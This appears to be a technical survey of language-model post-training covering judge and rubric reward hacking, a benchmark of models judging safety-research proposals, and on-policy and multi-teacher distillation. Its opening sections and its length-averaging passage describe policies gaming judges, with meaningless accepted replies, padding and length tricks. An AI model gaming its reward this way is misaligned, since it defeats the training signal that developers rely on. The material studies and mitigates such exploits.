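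Across 36 runs with seven judges, the policy exploited its judge in 12. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which combines the judge's error rate on a pattern with the policy's tendency to produce it. The error rate alone identified the correct pattern in six of these runs, and the policy's tendency alone did so in two. In five, the first exploited pattern ranked first on neither factor. Six further runs used only two patterns each, chosen so that exposure and one of the single factors gave different predictions, and exposure predicted the exploited pattern correctly in all six. Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin, because a pattern took hold only after earning a few hundred rewards.

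A more accurate judge could be easier to exploit. One judge graded 97.9% of the policy's answers correctly (averaged over right and wrong answers), but the policy exploited it on hard prompts in all three runs. The model that judge was built from graded only 93.3% correctly but was exploited in just one run. The more accurate judge was better on ordinary answers, but it accepted two of the meaningless patterns on over 60% of problems. The answers used to test it contained too few of these patterns to reveal the weakness.

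All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. When the policy rarely gets a right answer, a meaningless reply that the judge wrongly accepts may earn the only reward in its group. GRPO then gives that reply a large advantage, about 2.6 times what it would get on the easy problems. Hard prompts reduce the number of groups in which every answer succeeds, but they also make a judge's mistakes more influential. But the hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

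The study's main weakness is that the researchers put the flaws into the policy themselves. In most runs, the planted replies made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the study used only one small policy. The audit also needs a list of patterns to measure, so it would have had trouble with the invented policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which were tailored to each request and took the Llama model hundreds of steps to develop. But for known flaws, the audit can show which one to fix first with only about 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of the number in one training run.

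Fixing one flaw in a judge may just lead the policy to exploit another, as happened in four runs where a rule blocked one pattern. Blocking the pattern that had previously taken over delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps. Even after one exploit takes over, a pattern that the judge accepts more often can replace it, so exposure at the start doesn't predict the whole run. Choosing a judge with few flaws worked better. One of the seven judges, a small model trained specifically to verify answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

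### How policies exploit rubrics

A rubric adds its own weaknesses to those of the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random noise

Bias includes a preference for long answers, flattery, or answers that vouch for themselves. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the average bias.

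Even an unbiased judge can't make up for a badly designed rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied medical consultations and found that when the reward was a weighted sum of rubric criteria, a policy could miss the most important decision and regain the points with advice nobody had asked for. During training, the policy's answers met more of the rubric's criteria but became less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured by separate criteria from physicians. In one answer about an emergency, the advice to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters.

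The remedy was to group related criteria and give credit only if all the criteria in a group hold. In the chest-pain example, the first three criteria could form an emergency group worth 6 points and the other three an information group worth 4. Answer A would still get 0.6, but answer B would fall from 0.7 to 0.4. In the medical experiment, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, which suggests that the way the criteria are added up is only part of the problem. Making answers shorter recovered almost none, so length wasn't the main cause.

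A policy can also exploit vague wording in a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes policies that meet a criterion literally while defeating its purpose, for example by padding an answer when the rubric rewards completeness. It suggests watching for rubric scores that diverge from human preferences and checking whether an answer really contains the reasoning steps it claims to contain. Both checks require a judgment that the rubric itself doesn't provide.

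*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step, according to *RubricArmor* (2026), so the policy doesn't optimize one fixed rubric. This should make it harder for the policy to specialize in a few easy criteria. Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot, and a judge that favors long answers will probably favor them whichever criteria remain. *RubricArmor* tries to repair defects in rubrics before training starts, and the two methods can work together.

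### Judging research proposals

A physician can usually tell whether a medical rubric is missing an important criterion, but in some fields even experts disagree about what makes an answer good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where progress often has no clear measure.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience evaluated them, with four scoring each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, one researcher's preferences matched another's only 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce. After discussion, agreement was 68% for preferences the researchers held with strong confidence.

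The final benchmark has 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The team estimated that another researcher would match these labels 77% of the time, by drawing each proposal's score at random from one of the two researchers who hadn't taken part in the discussion. A more direct comparison gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and nearly all of them were within the range expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general agent benchmarks. There are so few pairs that each score has a margin of about ten points either way, which is too wide to rank the models reliably, but the results do show a gap between the best model and the researchers.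 More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% but didn't consistently improve any other model's score.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. Changing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how closely a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs with different questions.

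A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that the researchers who labeled the proposals spent only about ten minutes on each, including discussion, and that the models used few tokens and had no web search. Both might do better with more time. The labels record which proposals the researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful results.

Models do much better when they can run experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used less than half as much compute on experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the uncertainty is wide (a factor of 1.15 to 4.37). A model in this setting can abandon an idea when the results are poor, whereas a judge of proposals has to assess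 the idea before there are any results.

A judge that is right 60% of the time could still provide a useful reward if its mistakes were random, because they would partly cancel out over thousands of verdicts. Lin and colleagues' predictor was only slightly more accurate, and the policy trained on it still improved, but they kept correcting the predictor with real experiments. A judge that overvalues proposals that stick closely to the question would make the same mistake at every step, and the policy would learn to write such proposals. Experiments could show whether a safety proposal's method works, but people would still have to judge whether the question was worth studying.

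## How a fixed teacher supplies a reward for every token

A reward model or judge usually gives a whole answer one score, whereas a teacher can score every token using the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. Training a student on those probabilities is called distillation, and the teacher's weights stay fixed throughout.

### Learning from the teacher's answers

In offline distillation, the teacher writes answers to many prompts, and the student learns to predict each token of those answers from the text before it. The loss for each token is

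−log(student's probability for the token the teacher wrote)

Training on a teacher's answers takes only their text, and several projects can reuse the same answers. In *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model that had not yet been through post-training, on such answers to 400,000 prompts. The model then scored 60% on AIME 2024. Gains slowed as the training data grew, and the researchers estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts.

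The student gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because a good teacher's answers rarely contain them. Suppose about one in every 1,000 tokens the student writes is one the teacher would avoid. A 2,000-token solution has an 86% chance of containing at least one such token. After that, the student is continuing a text unlike those in its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely.

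*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) calls this gap exposure bias. DAgger, an older imitation-learning method, dealt with it by asking an expert what to do in the situations the learner had reached. Thinking Machines compares offline distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice gets into.

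### Grading the student's own tokens

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token, given the text before it.
3. The trainer computes an advantage for every token.
4. The optimizer makes a policy-gradient update with those advantages.

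The advantage is

advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

It is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does, and negative if the teacher finds it less likely. Suppose that only three tokens are possible at some point in an answer:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.69 |
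| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.03 |

If the student writes A, the update makes A more likely. If it writes B, the update makes B less likely, and is about five times as strong. The average advantage, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.82. The negative of this average is the reverse KL divergence, which training reduces toward zero. It is the average of log(student/teacher) over tokens the student writes.

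Offline distillation reduces the forward KL divergence, which averages log(teacher/student) over the teacher's choices. Here it is only 0.37, because the teacher hardly ever writes B, so the student's high probability for B barely affects the average. Reverse KL gives much more weight to tokens that the student writes and the teacher wouldn't. But the teacher can only score tokens that the student writes, which is one reason developers often do some offline distillation first.

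Thinking Machines could turn a reinforcement-learning program with a KL penalty into on-policy distillation by changing one line, so that the penalty pulls the student toward the teacher instead of toward the model the student started from. This method needs no other reward.

The company's implementation scores each token only by its own advantage, ignoring what the token leads to. In one example, the student, a small Qwen3 model, answered a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher, a larger Qwen3 model, penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it. The teacher's scores measure how likely each step is given the previous ones, so a correct answer earns no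 extra reward.

### What a score for every token saves

A pass-or-fail verdict contains at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. If only 5% of attempts pass, a verdict contains about 0.29 bits on average. A teacher gives a 1,000-token answer 1,000 scores, one per token, so the information grows with the answer's length. If GRPO samples eight attempts at a hard problem and all of them fail, it gets no signal, but a teacher can still score every token. A teacher can also score unfinished answers, so long rollouts are sometimes unnecessary.

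Thinking Machines measured the savings by applying on-policy distillation to the model that had scored 60% on AIME 2024. The model reached 70% after about 150 steps. The table compares the compute this used with the estimated compute for further offline distillation, in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

| Way of going from 60% to 70% | Running the teacher | Training the student |
|---|---|---|
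| More offline distillation (extrapolated) | 34 | 15 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.84 | 0.82 |

On-policy distillation took 1.66 units in total. If the teacher's answers already exist, the offline method needs only the 15 units for the student, 9 times as much. If the teacher still has to generate them, the offline total is 49 units, about 30 times as much. Both ratios depend on an extrapolated trend. They include running the teacher but not creating it, and they exclude the first 400,000 prompts, which both methods share.

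The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), as Thinking Machines quotes it, compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both started from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after offline distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The 1,800 GPU-hours can hardly include training the teacher, since reinforcement learning on the student alone took about ten times as many.

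Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. This student matched its teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, so in total it took 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning. But a developer who wanted just one such model would save nothing, because training both the teacher and the student takes 1% to 2% more compute than training the teacher alone. Distillation does save compute for a developer who already has a suitable teacher or wants to train several students with it.

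The company's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for strategies that work, while distillation copies the final strategy directly. Distillation can also work with very few prompts. In another run, the student roughly matched the teacher after training on 5,120 answers to a single mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning on one problem often just teaches the model to memorize the answer.

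### Combining several specialists

A teacher can also restore abilities that later training has damaged. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. The team then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on ordinary chat prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%.

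By 2026, developers were using a larger version of this idea, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, to build general-purpose models. They train a separate specialist for each kind of work and then combine the specialists' abilities in one student. Training a single model on all the rewards at once is awkward in practice. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a 314-billion-parameter model from South Korea's Motif Technologies, reports that checkers in different domains differ greatly in speed and in the spread of their rewards. Mixing unrelated rewards also ties together problems that would otherwise stay separate. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that good performance across several domains was hard to achieve when reinforcement learning covered them all together.

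The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a base model to get a shared starting checkpoint.
2. Make a copy for each domain and train it with that domain's rewards.
3. Have the student, usually another copy of the shared checkpoint, answer prompts from every domain.
4. Send each answer to the specialist for its domain, and train the student on that specialist's token scores.

The published designs differ mainly in how the specialists are trained and how much of their probability distribution is used to train the student. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company Upstage. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the successor to the DeepSeek models discussed earlier.

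| Report | Teachers | How the teachers learned | What the student is compared with at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | 12 | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks | The teacher's probabilities for all 196,608 tokens |
| *Motif 3* | 7 | Six by GRPO, one by fine-tuning on solutions that passed tests | The teacher's probability for the token written |
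| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | 5 | Mainly reinforcement learning with PPO | The teacher's distribution, with less weight where the two models' top choices differ |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | One per domain | Fine-tuning, then GRPO guided by reward models | The teacher's probabilities for all tokens |

Comparing only the token that the student sampled takes little memory but makes training noisy. In the three-token example, a single draw gives +0.69, −3.40 or −0.03, depending on which token is drawn. Zhang points out that a negative score also lowers one token's probability without indicating which token should replace it. Using the full distribution solves both problems, because each update then includes the teacher's preference for A.

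Sending the teacher's full distribution would have taken about 26 gigabytes for each small batch in Solar Open 2, so the developers sent the 4,096 numbers from which the teacher's last layer computes its probabilities and recomputed the probabilities on the student's side. This reduced the data by a factor of 48. The twelve teachers, with 250 billion parameters each, didn't fit on the processors together, so the system kept one loaded and swapped in the others as needed. Each prompt goes to only one specialist teacher, so adding teachers doesn't increase the amount of grading.

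KMed-31B's developers changed the score itself by comparing the specialist with the base model it was trained from, instead of with the student. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the base model gives it 0.5, the token scores log(0.6/0.5), or +0.18, whatever probability the student assigns. This isolates what the specialist learned during its extra training.

### Where the specialists' skill comes from

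Distillation combines the specialists' abilities in one model, but the specialists must be trained first, and that is the resource-intensive part. Nearly all of them became better than the shared checkpoint through reinforcement learning, with rewards from checkers, reward models and judges. The exception in *Motif 3* is the software-engineering teacher, but a program had selected its training examples by running tests.

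Solar Open 2 uses no reward for correct answers during distillation, arguing that the specialist teachers' probabilities already reflect the rewards they were trained on. Without that reward there is no group average to compute, so one rollout per prompt is enough. This approach gives up the chance to surpass the teachers, and the goal is only to match them.

They also note that the student can't hack an outcome reward if its training doesn't use one. Thinking Machines similarly calls reverse KL "unhackable", because a low divergence always corresponds to behavior to which the teacher assigns high probability. But a teacher may have learned undesirable behavior from its own reward. Motif 3's specialist for professional work trained on a language-model judge's comparisons of documents. Its chat specialist trained partly on a reward that depended on length. A Korean answer that passed the judge's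 rubric earned 1.5 points if it had between 512 and 1,023 tokens, but 0.5 if it had fewer than 256. A student that imitates these specialists is likely to acquire their preferences, including any mistaken ones, even though it never trains on their rewards.

### Cheaper ways to combine them

Developers can also combine specialists that share a starting checkpoint by merging their weights. They subtract the checkpoint's weights from each specialist's to find what training changed, then add a multiple of every specialist's changes back to the checkpoint. This takes no further training. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* rejects weight merging because of a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain makes another worse. According to *SMOPD* (2026), Ma and colleagues showed that multi-teacher distillation beats merging, mixed rewards, and reinforcement learning on each domain in turn.

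Other comparisons favor the simpler methods. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following from Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. They then combined the specialists of each size in several ways. The table gives average scores on six tests, and its last row gives the average of the specialists' scores, each in its own domain.

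| Method | 9 billion | 4 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 57.1 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| The same, with rescaled scores | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |
| Weight merging | 60.5 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
| Offline distillation | 62.6 | 55.9 | 32.9 |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 61.8 | 54.1 | 32.2 |

Merging recovered about 74% of the specialists' gain at the largest size and more at the others. Offline distillation did better than the specialists. However, offline training used teacher answers of up to about 16,000 tokens, while on-policy training cut off the student's answers at about 8,000, so the results don't show which method is better for the same compute.

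In these runs, on-policy distillation also had the problem that the specialists' token scores varied by very different amounts. The instruction-following specialist's scores varied 2.3 to 4.4 times as much as those of all three specialists pooled, while the mathematics specialist's varied about half as much. At the start of the 4-billion-parameter run, instruction following supplied 94% of the combined gradient, although each specialist had equal weight. The students gained nothing in mathematics. Li and colleagues multiplied each domain's advantages by a factor between 0.25 and 4 to make their spreads more alike. This produced the improvement in the table's third row.

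Merging can also be the first step of distillation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used five specialist models for tasks that involve images, such as reading documents and finding buttons on a screen. The base model averaged 58.1, and the specialists averaged 70.9 in their own domains. Merging the specialists with equal weights gave a score of 67.6 without further training, which closed 74% of the gap. The base model needed 200 updates of on-policy distillation to get that far. When distillation started from the merged model instead, 50 updates raised the score to 69.8, closing about 91% of the gap.

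The methods that use less compute did much worse in *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Its six specialists had gone through large-scale fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, and had moved far from the shared checkpoint.

| Method | Share of the specialists' average gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Offline distillation | 11–24% |
| Weight merging | 24–42% |
| Plain multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 30% |
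| Best earlier method, which starts from a merge | 80% |
| Their full recipe | 97% |

The full recipe starts from an average of all the models' weights. It trains on prompts that a specialist solves and the original student doesn't, and gives every specialist equal influence regardless of answer length. A frozen copy of the merged model serves as an extra teacher, to keep the student from losing what it already knows. A short final round works on any ability that still lags. Before that round, the student had recovered 91% of the specialists' advantage. Weighting every token equally instead of every specialist cut recovery by 31 percentage points, as did removing the extra teacher, and starting from the unmerged student cut it by 20. The specialists were only 3.57 points better than the student on average, so these differences are small in absolute terms. The step from 80% to 97% recovery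 is worth about 0.6 points.

Liang and colleagues believe the results conflict because some specialists move further from their starting point than others. They cite findings that merging or well-tuned offline distillation recovers most of the gain for specialists trained only by reinforcement learning, which tend to stay close to their starting point. In one of these studies, by Xie and colleagues, which Chang and colleagues also cite, tuned offline distillation matched the on-policy method. The training recipe alone doesn't show how far a specialist has moved, because Chang and colleagues' specialists had also gone through different mixtures of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and merging worked well for them. A developer can merge the specialists and test whether the result is good enough, which takes little compute. If it isn't, distillation can start from the merged model, which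 was a better starting point than the shared checkpoint in both experiments. Liang and colleagues' full recipe took 585 GPU-hours, not counting the training of the six specialists.

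## Where a fixed teacher's guidance stops helping

On-policy distillation makes a student more likely to write the tokens its teacher prefers. This raises the student's accuracy only if those tokens lead to better answers when the student writes the rest. Several 2026 experiments showed cases where they didn't, some with teachers much stronger than the student.

### Problems already within reach

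*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured how much Qwen3 students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters gain from one teacher, Qwen3-8B. In some runs the teacher and student answered directly, and in others they reasoned at length first, which Qwen calls thinking mode. Before the thinking runs, the students learned the format from short solutions by other models or from the teacher's own long ones. The team tested each student on three sets of math problems, with 32 or 48 attempts per problem. The table gives average scores for the direct runs and for the thinking runs that began with short solutions.

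| Student | Before: one attempt | Before: at least one success | After: one attempt | Teacher: one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, direct | 42.7% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 59.5% |
| 1.7 billion, direct | 29.4% | 64.6% | 44.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.6 billion, direct | 4.8% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 59.5% |
| 4 billion, thinking | 53.2% | 76.8% | 65.1% | 85.7% |
| 1.7 billion, thinking | 35.8% | 66.4% | 39.2% | 85.7% |
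| 0.6 billion, thinking | 23.8% | 59.1% | 29.4% | 85.7% |

In all 27 combinations of size, training setup and test, the distilled student's accuracy on one attempt stayed below the share of problems it had solved at least once in dozens of attempts before distillation. A student could improve a lot and still fall short of that share. Stronger evidence is that problems the student had never solved before distillation contributed at most an eighth of the improvement.

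Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Their distilled students clearly outperformed the original model with up to 64 attempts each, but the original caught up as the number grew, so distillation had mostly made the students find solutions in fewer attempts.

*Solving Without Stopping* reports two clear exceptions. In thinking mode, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 40% of the AIME 2026 problems at least once before distillation and 70% afterwards. On grade-school problems from GSM8K, the smallest student, answering directly, went from 74.5% to 94.5% as it learned to write its answers down. The smaller students made no such gain on AIME 2026, and they ended further below the teacher. Without thinking, the largest student reached 92% of the teacher's accuracy and the smallest reached 55%.

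### Learning to solve but not to stop

In thinking mode, a model writes a special marker to end its reasoning before it gives its answer. Early in distillation, the students largely stopped writing this marker. Between the first five training steps and the next five, the share of responses containing it fell from 62% to 21% for the 4-billion-parameter student and from 58% to 11% for the 0.6-billion-parameter student.

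On-policy distillation scores the end-of-reasoning marker like any other token. Where a student ended its reasoning, the teacher usually gave the marker a high probability, with a median of 98% for the largest student and 67% for the smallest. But in a typical answer that ran into the length limit, the teacher never gave the marker a probability above about one in ten million. A teacher normally stops after a finished derivation, which a small student's rambling text seldom contains, so the token scores did not push these answers to end.

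Training therefore kept the stops that came with right answers and removed most of the others. Before distillation, 52% of the largest student's stops came with a right answer, compared with 4% of the smallest student's, so the smallest was left with almost none. It hit the length limit in 63% of its test answers after distillation, up from 39%. Some of these unfinished answers already contained the solution. On problems where the team could check, the correct number appeared in 24% of them, against about 4% expected by chance.

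Students that answered directly still ended their responses normally. Much of the small thinking students' problem was that they didn't end theirs, but a developer who looked only at test scores would probably conclude that they had failed to learn mathematics.

### Stronger teachers that taught no better

Wang and colleagues also compared two teachers, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, both trained with GRPO. The students were a 1.7-billion-parameter base model and the same model after ordinary post-training. The team limited extreme token scores for the second student. The base model's averages cover seven mathematics tests, and the second student's cover the four hardest.

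| Student | Teacher | Teacher's average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.7 billion | 50.2% | 28.1% |
| Base model | 4 billion | 65.4% | 26.7% |
| Post-trained model | 1.7 billion | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Post-trained model | 4 billion | 54.0% | 34.4% |

Using a teacher 15 to 20 points stronger made almost no difference. The base model learned slightly less from the stronger teacher and the post-trained model slightly more, but these gaps of about a point may be noise. The paper describes the base model as stuck near 2% on AIME 2025 under the 4-billion-parameter teacher, which is hard to reconcile with the 9.4% to 13.5% in its main results.

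To explain the failure, Wang and colleagues compared the average token scores that each teacher gave to the student's correct and incorrect answers. The 4-billion-parameter teacher gave higher average scores to the incorrect answers throughout training. The smaller teacher did the same at first but later gave higher scores to the correct answers, and accuracy then rose.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) propose two conditions for success. The teacher must reason similarly enough to the student, and it must have learned something that the student's own training didn't include.

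One experiment tested compatibility between teacher and student by training a 1.7-billion-parameter base model in two separate runs, each with a different 4-billion-parameter teacher. The teachers had broadly similar scores, but one had been through ordinary post-training and the other was a base model trained only with GRPO. The GRPO teacher's most likely tokens overlapped more with the student's from the start, and its student did consistently better. The overlap later became similar in the two runs, but the difference in accuracy remained.

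To test the role of new knowledge, Li and colleagues used a model's predecessor as its teacher. The student was JustRL-1.5B, which another team had produced by applying reinforcement learning to a DeepSeek model of the same size. With that DeepSeek model as the teacher, the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues then tried a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same training pipeline as the first. This teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, but the student fell to almost exactly the same level as with the first teacher. The two teachers apparently rated the student's tokens almost identically despite their difference in size.

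When JustRL-1.5B taught the model it was trained from, the student closed more than 80% of the performance gap between them. A 7-billion-parameter teacher produced no improvement in the same student. The overlap between the teacher's and student's 16 most likely tokens rose from about 72% to over 91% in the successful run but hardly changed in the failed one. These results fit the practice of branching specialist teachers from a shared checkpoint, since each specialist reasons much like the student but has learned something new from its own rewards.

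The failed run also shows a limit of Wang and colleagues' diagnostic. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from the student, the 7-billion-parameter teacher scored the correct one higher 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL-1.5B. A teacher can therefore usually score correct answers above incorrect ones and still fail to improve the student. Li and colleagues suspect that the teacher's token scores push the student's weights in conflicting directions and largely cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

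A poor match between student and teacher can be partly repaired. When the student first trained on 200,000 answers written by the teacher, on-policy distillation began with more overlap between the two and ended with better accuracy. Using the teacher's own training prompts also helped, but it made the student's answers much less varied.

A mismatch between teacher and student can also make training collapse. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B once with a teacher from its own family and once with a reasoning model from the newer Qwen3 family. The first run improved steadily. In the second, the answers kept getting longer and accuracy fell within about 100 steps. The newer teacher gave very low probability to many of the student's tokens, so the student received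 large penalties but no indication of what to write instead.

To remedy this, they train the student to predict the teacher's most likely token at each point in the student's own text. They add this to GRPO with automatically checked answers and gradually reduce the teacher's weight to zero. On six sets of math problems, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 25.7% with reverse-KL distillation, 43.4% with an improved version of GRPO and 45.6% with the combined method. Most of the gain over distillation therefore came from the checker, and the teacher added about two points.

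### Scores that become less reliable in long answers

In a long answer, the teacher's scores for later tokens may be less useful than its scores for early ones. Li and colleagues took student solutions longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points above the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the gap was only two points, so the teacher could rarely correct a solution that far along.

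Training with a maximum length of 3,000 or 7,000 tokens worked best. With 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable in its later stages. At 15,000, the student's token choices first became erratic at the ends of its answers, and the problem then spread toward the beginning. Plain distillation may therefore be unstable for coding agents and other systems that act over many steps, since they produce text at least this long.

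The student can also raise its reward by changing the length of its answer, without solving the problem. Some implementations average the token scores over the answer. Suppose a wrong solution has 100 tokens with scores that sum to −50, for an average of −0.5. Adding 900 predictable filler tokens that score zero raises the average to −0.05. A student can also write a short opening to which the teacher assigns high probability and end the answer there. Wang and colleagues observed both behaviors, with average scores rising as accuracy fell.

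Thinking Machines' description of reverse KL as "unhackable" needs a qualification, because a short, empty answer can be useless even when the teacher assigns each of its tokens a high probability. Averaging over tokens also rewards changes in length unrelated to the teacher's preferences.

Wang and colleagues limited the damage by shrinking extreme scores. One version caps them at fixed limits, and the other replaces a score x with log(1 + |x|), keeping its sign, so −3.40 becomes −1.48 and +0.69 becomes +0.52. With the smaller teacher, the logarithmic version raised the base model's average from 28.1% to 30.4%. With the larger teacher, the logarithmic version made almost no difference, and fixed limits worked better.

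### Skills without facts

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, invented both facts and a skill so that they could test separately whether a student learns each from a teacher. Each fact was a random table that assigned a digit to every pair of digits, so a model had to memorize it. The skill was combining lookups in the right order. The students began by knowing 20 of the 25 tables and could work through a chain such as ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, where each ∘ stands for a lookup. They could almost never solve a branching problem such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), which requires holding one result while computing another.

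The researchers then trained one copy of each student on the five missing tables (the fact teacher) and another on branching problems (the skill teacher), and used these copies as teachers. Across four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, students of the skill teacher solved 79.1% of branching problems whose structure had appeared in neither the teacher's training nor their own. Students of the fact teacher answered 13.1% of single lookups from the new tables, and the best of them reached 33%. Their average accuracy was 0.5% on problems that chained several new lookups together.

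The skill result is hard to reconcile with the idea that distillation cannot take a student beyond what it could already do. In a control run with a teacher that had nothing new to teach, students solved 0.7% of the unfamiliar branching problems. A model with that success rate would solve at most about 21% of them in 32 independent attempts, far below the 79.1% that the distilled students solved in one attempt. Tang and Yang also cite the Qwen3 report, in which on-policy distillation raised the share of mathematics problems solved within 64 attempts and reinforcement learning did not. The students in *Solving Without Stopping* may have gained little reach because their teacher had few skills that they completely lacked and could learn.

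The student failed to learn facts mainly because of the loss, since reverse KL has little effect on a token that the student almost never writes. Suppose the right digit has a probability of 0.1% under the student and 99% under the teacher, and both models spread the rest evenly over the other nine digits. The forward KL gradient then raises the right digit's logit about 86 times as strongly as the reverse KL gradient does.

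Switching to forward KL, with the student still writing its own answers, raised accuracy on the new tables from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B. Having the teacher write the answers instead gave nearly the same results. For Qwen3-4B, a loss that mixes the two divergences did better, with 64.3% on facts and 86.4% on the skill. A developer can therefore fix much of this problem without a better teacher.

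Tang and Yang also tried reverse-KL distillation on ordinary questions. A teacher that had memorized answers about events from 2026 scored 84.6% on them, but its student fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. A mathematics teacher that scored 43.8% raised its student from 17.4% to 23.9%. That is 13 more problems out of 201 and closes only a quarter of the student's gap to its teacher, so this test is weaker evidence for a difference between facts and skills than the artificial one.

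### Students that overtook their teachers

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, found that students trained only to imitate a teacher can surpass it partway through training and then lose most of the lead. They trained small models to act in text-based environments, using forward KL on the students' own actions. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a small Gemma model started at a 16.5% success rate, compared with 68.9% for its 31-billion-parameter teacher. The student reached 82.8% but fell back to 73.7% by the end of training. The same rise and fall occurred in 9 of 11 runs with different distillation methods.

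Zhong and colleagues attribute this to two effects. Distillation improves the student's weak decisions, but it also makes the student less likely to take successful actions to which the teacher assigns low probability. The improvement is faster at first. In one task, the student had to heat an apple and put it on a side table. Over 15 updates, its probability of going to the microwave rose from about one in ten thousand to 87%. Its probability of heating the apple once there started at 82%, but the teacher gave that action only 7.6%. The student's probability fell to 58%, which was still high enough for the task to succeed.

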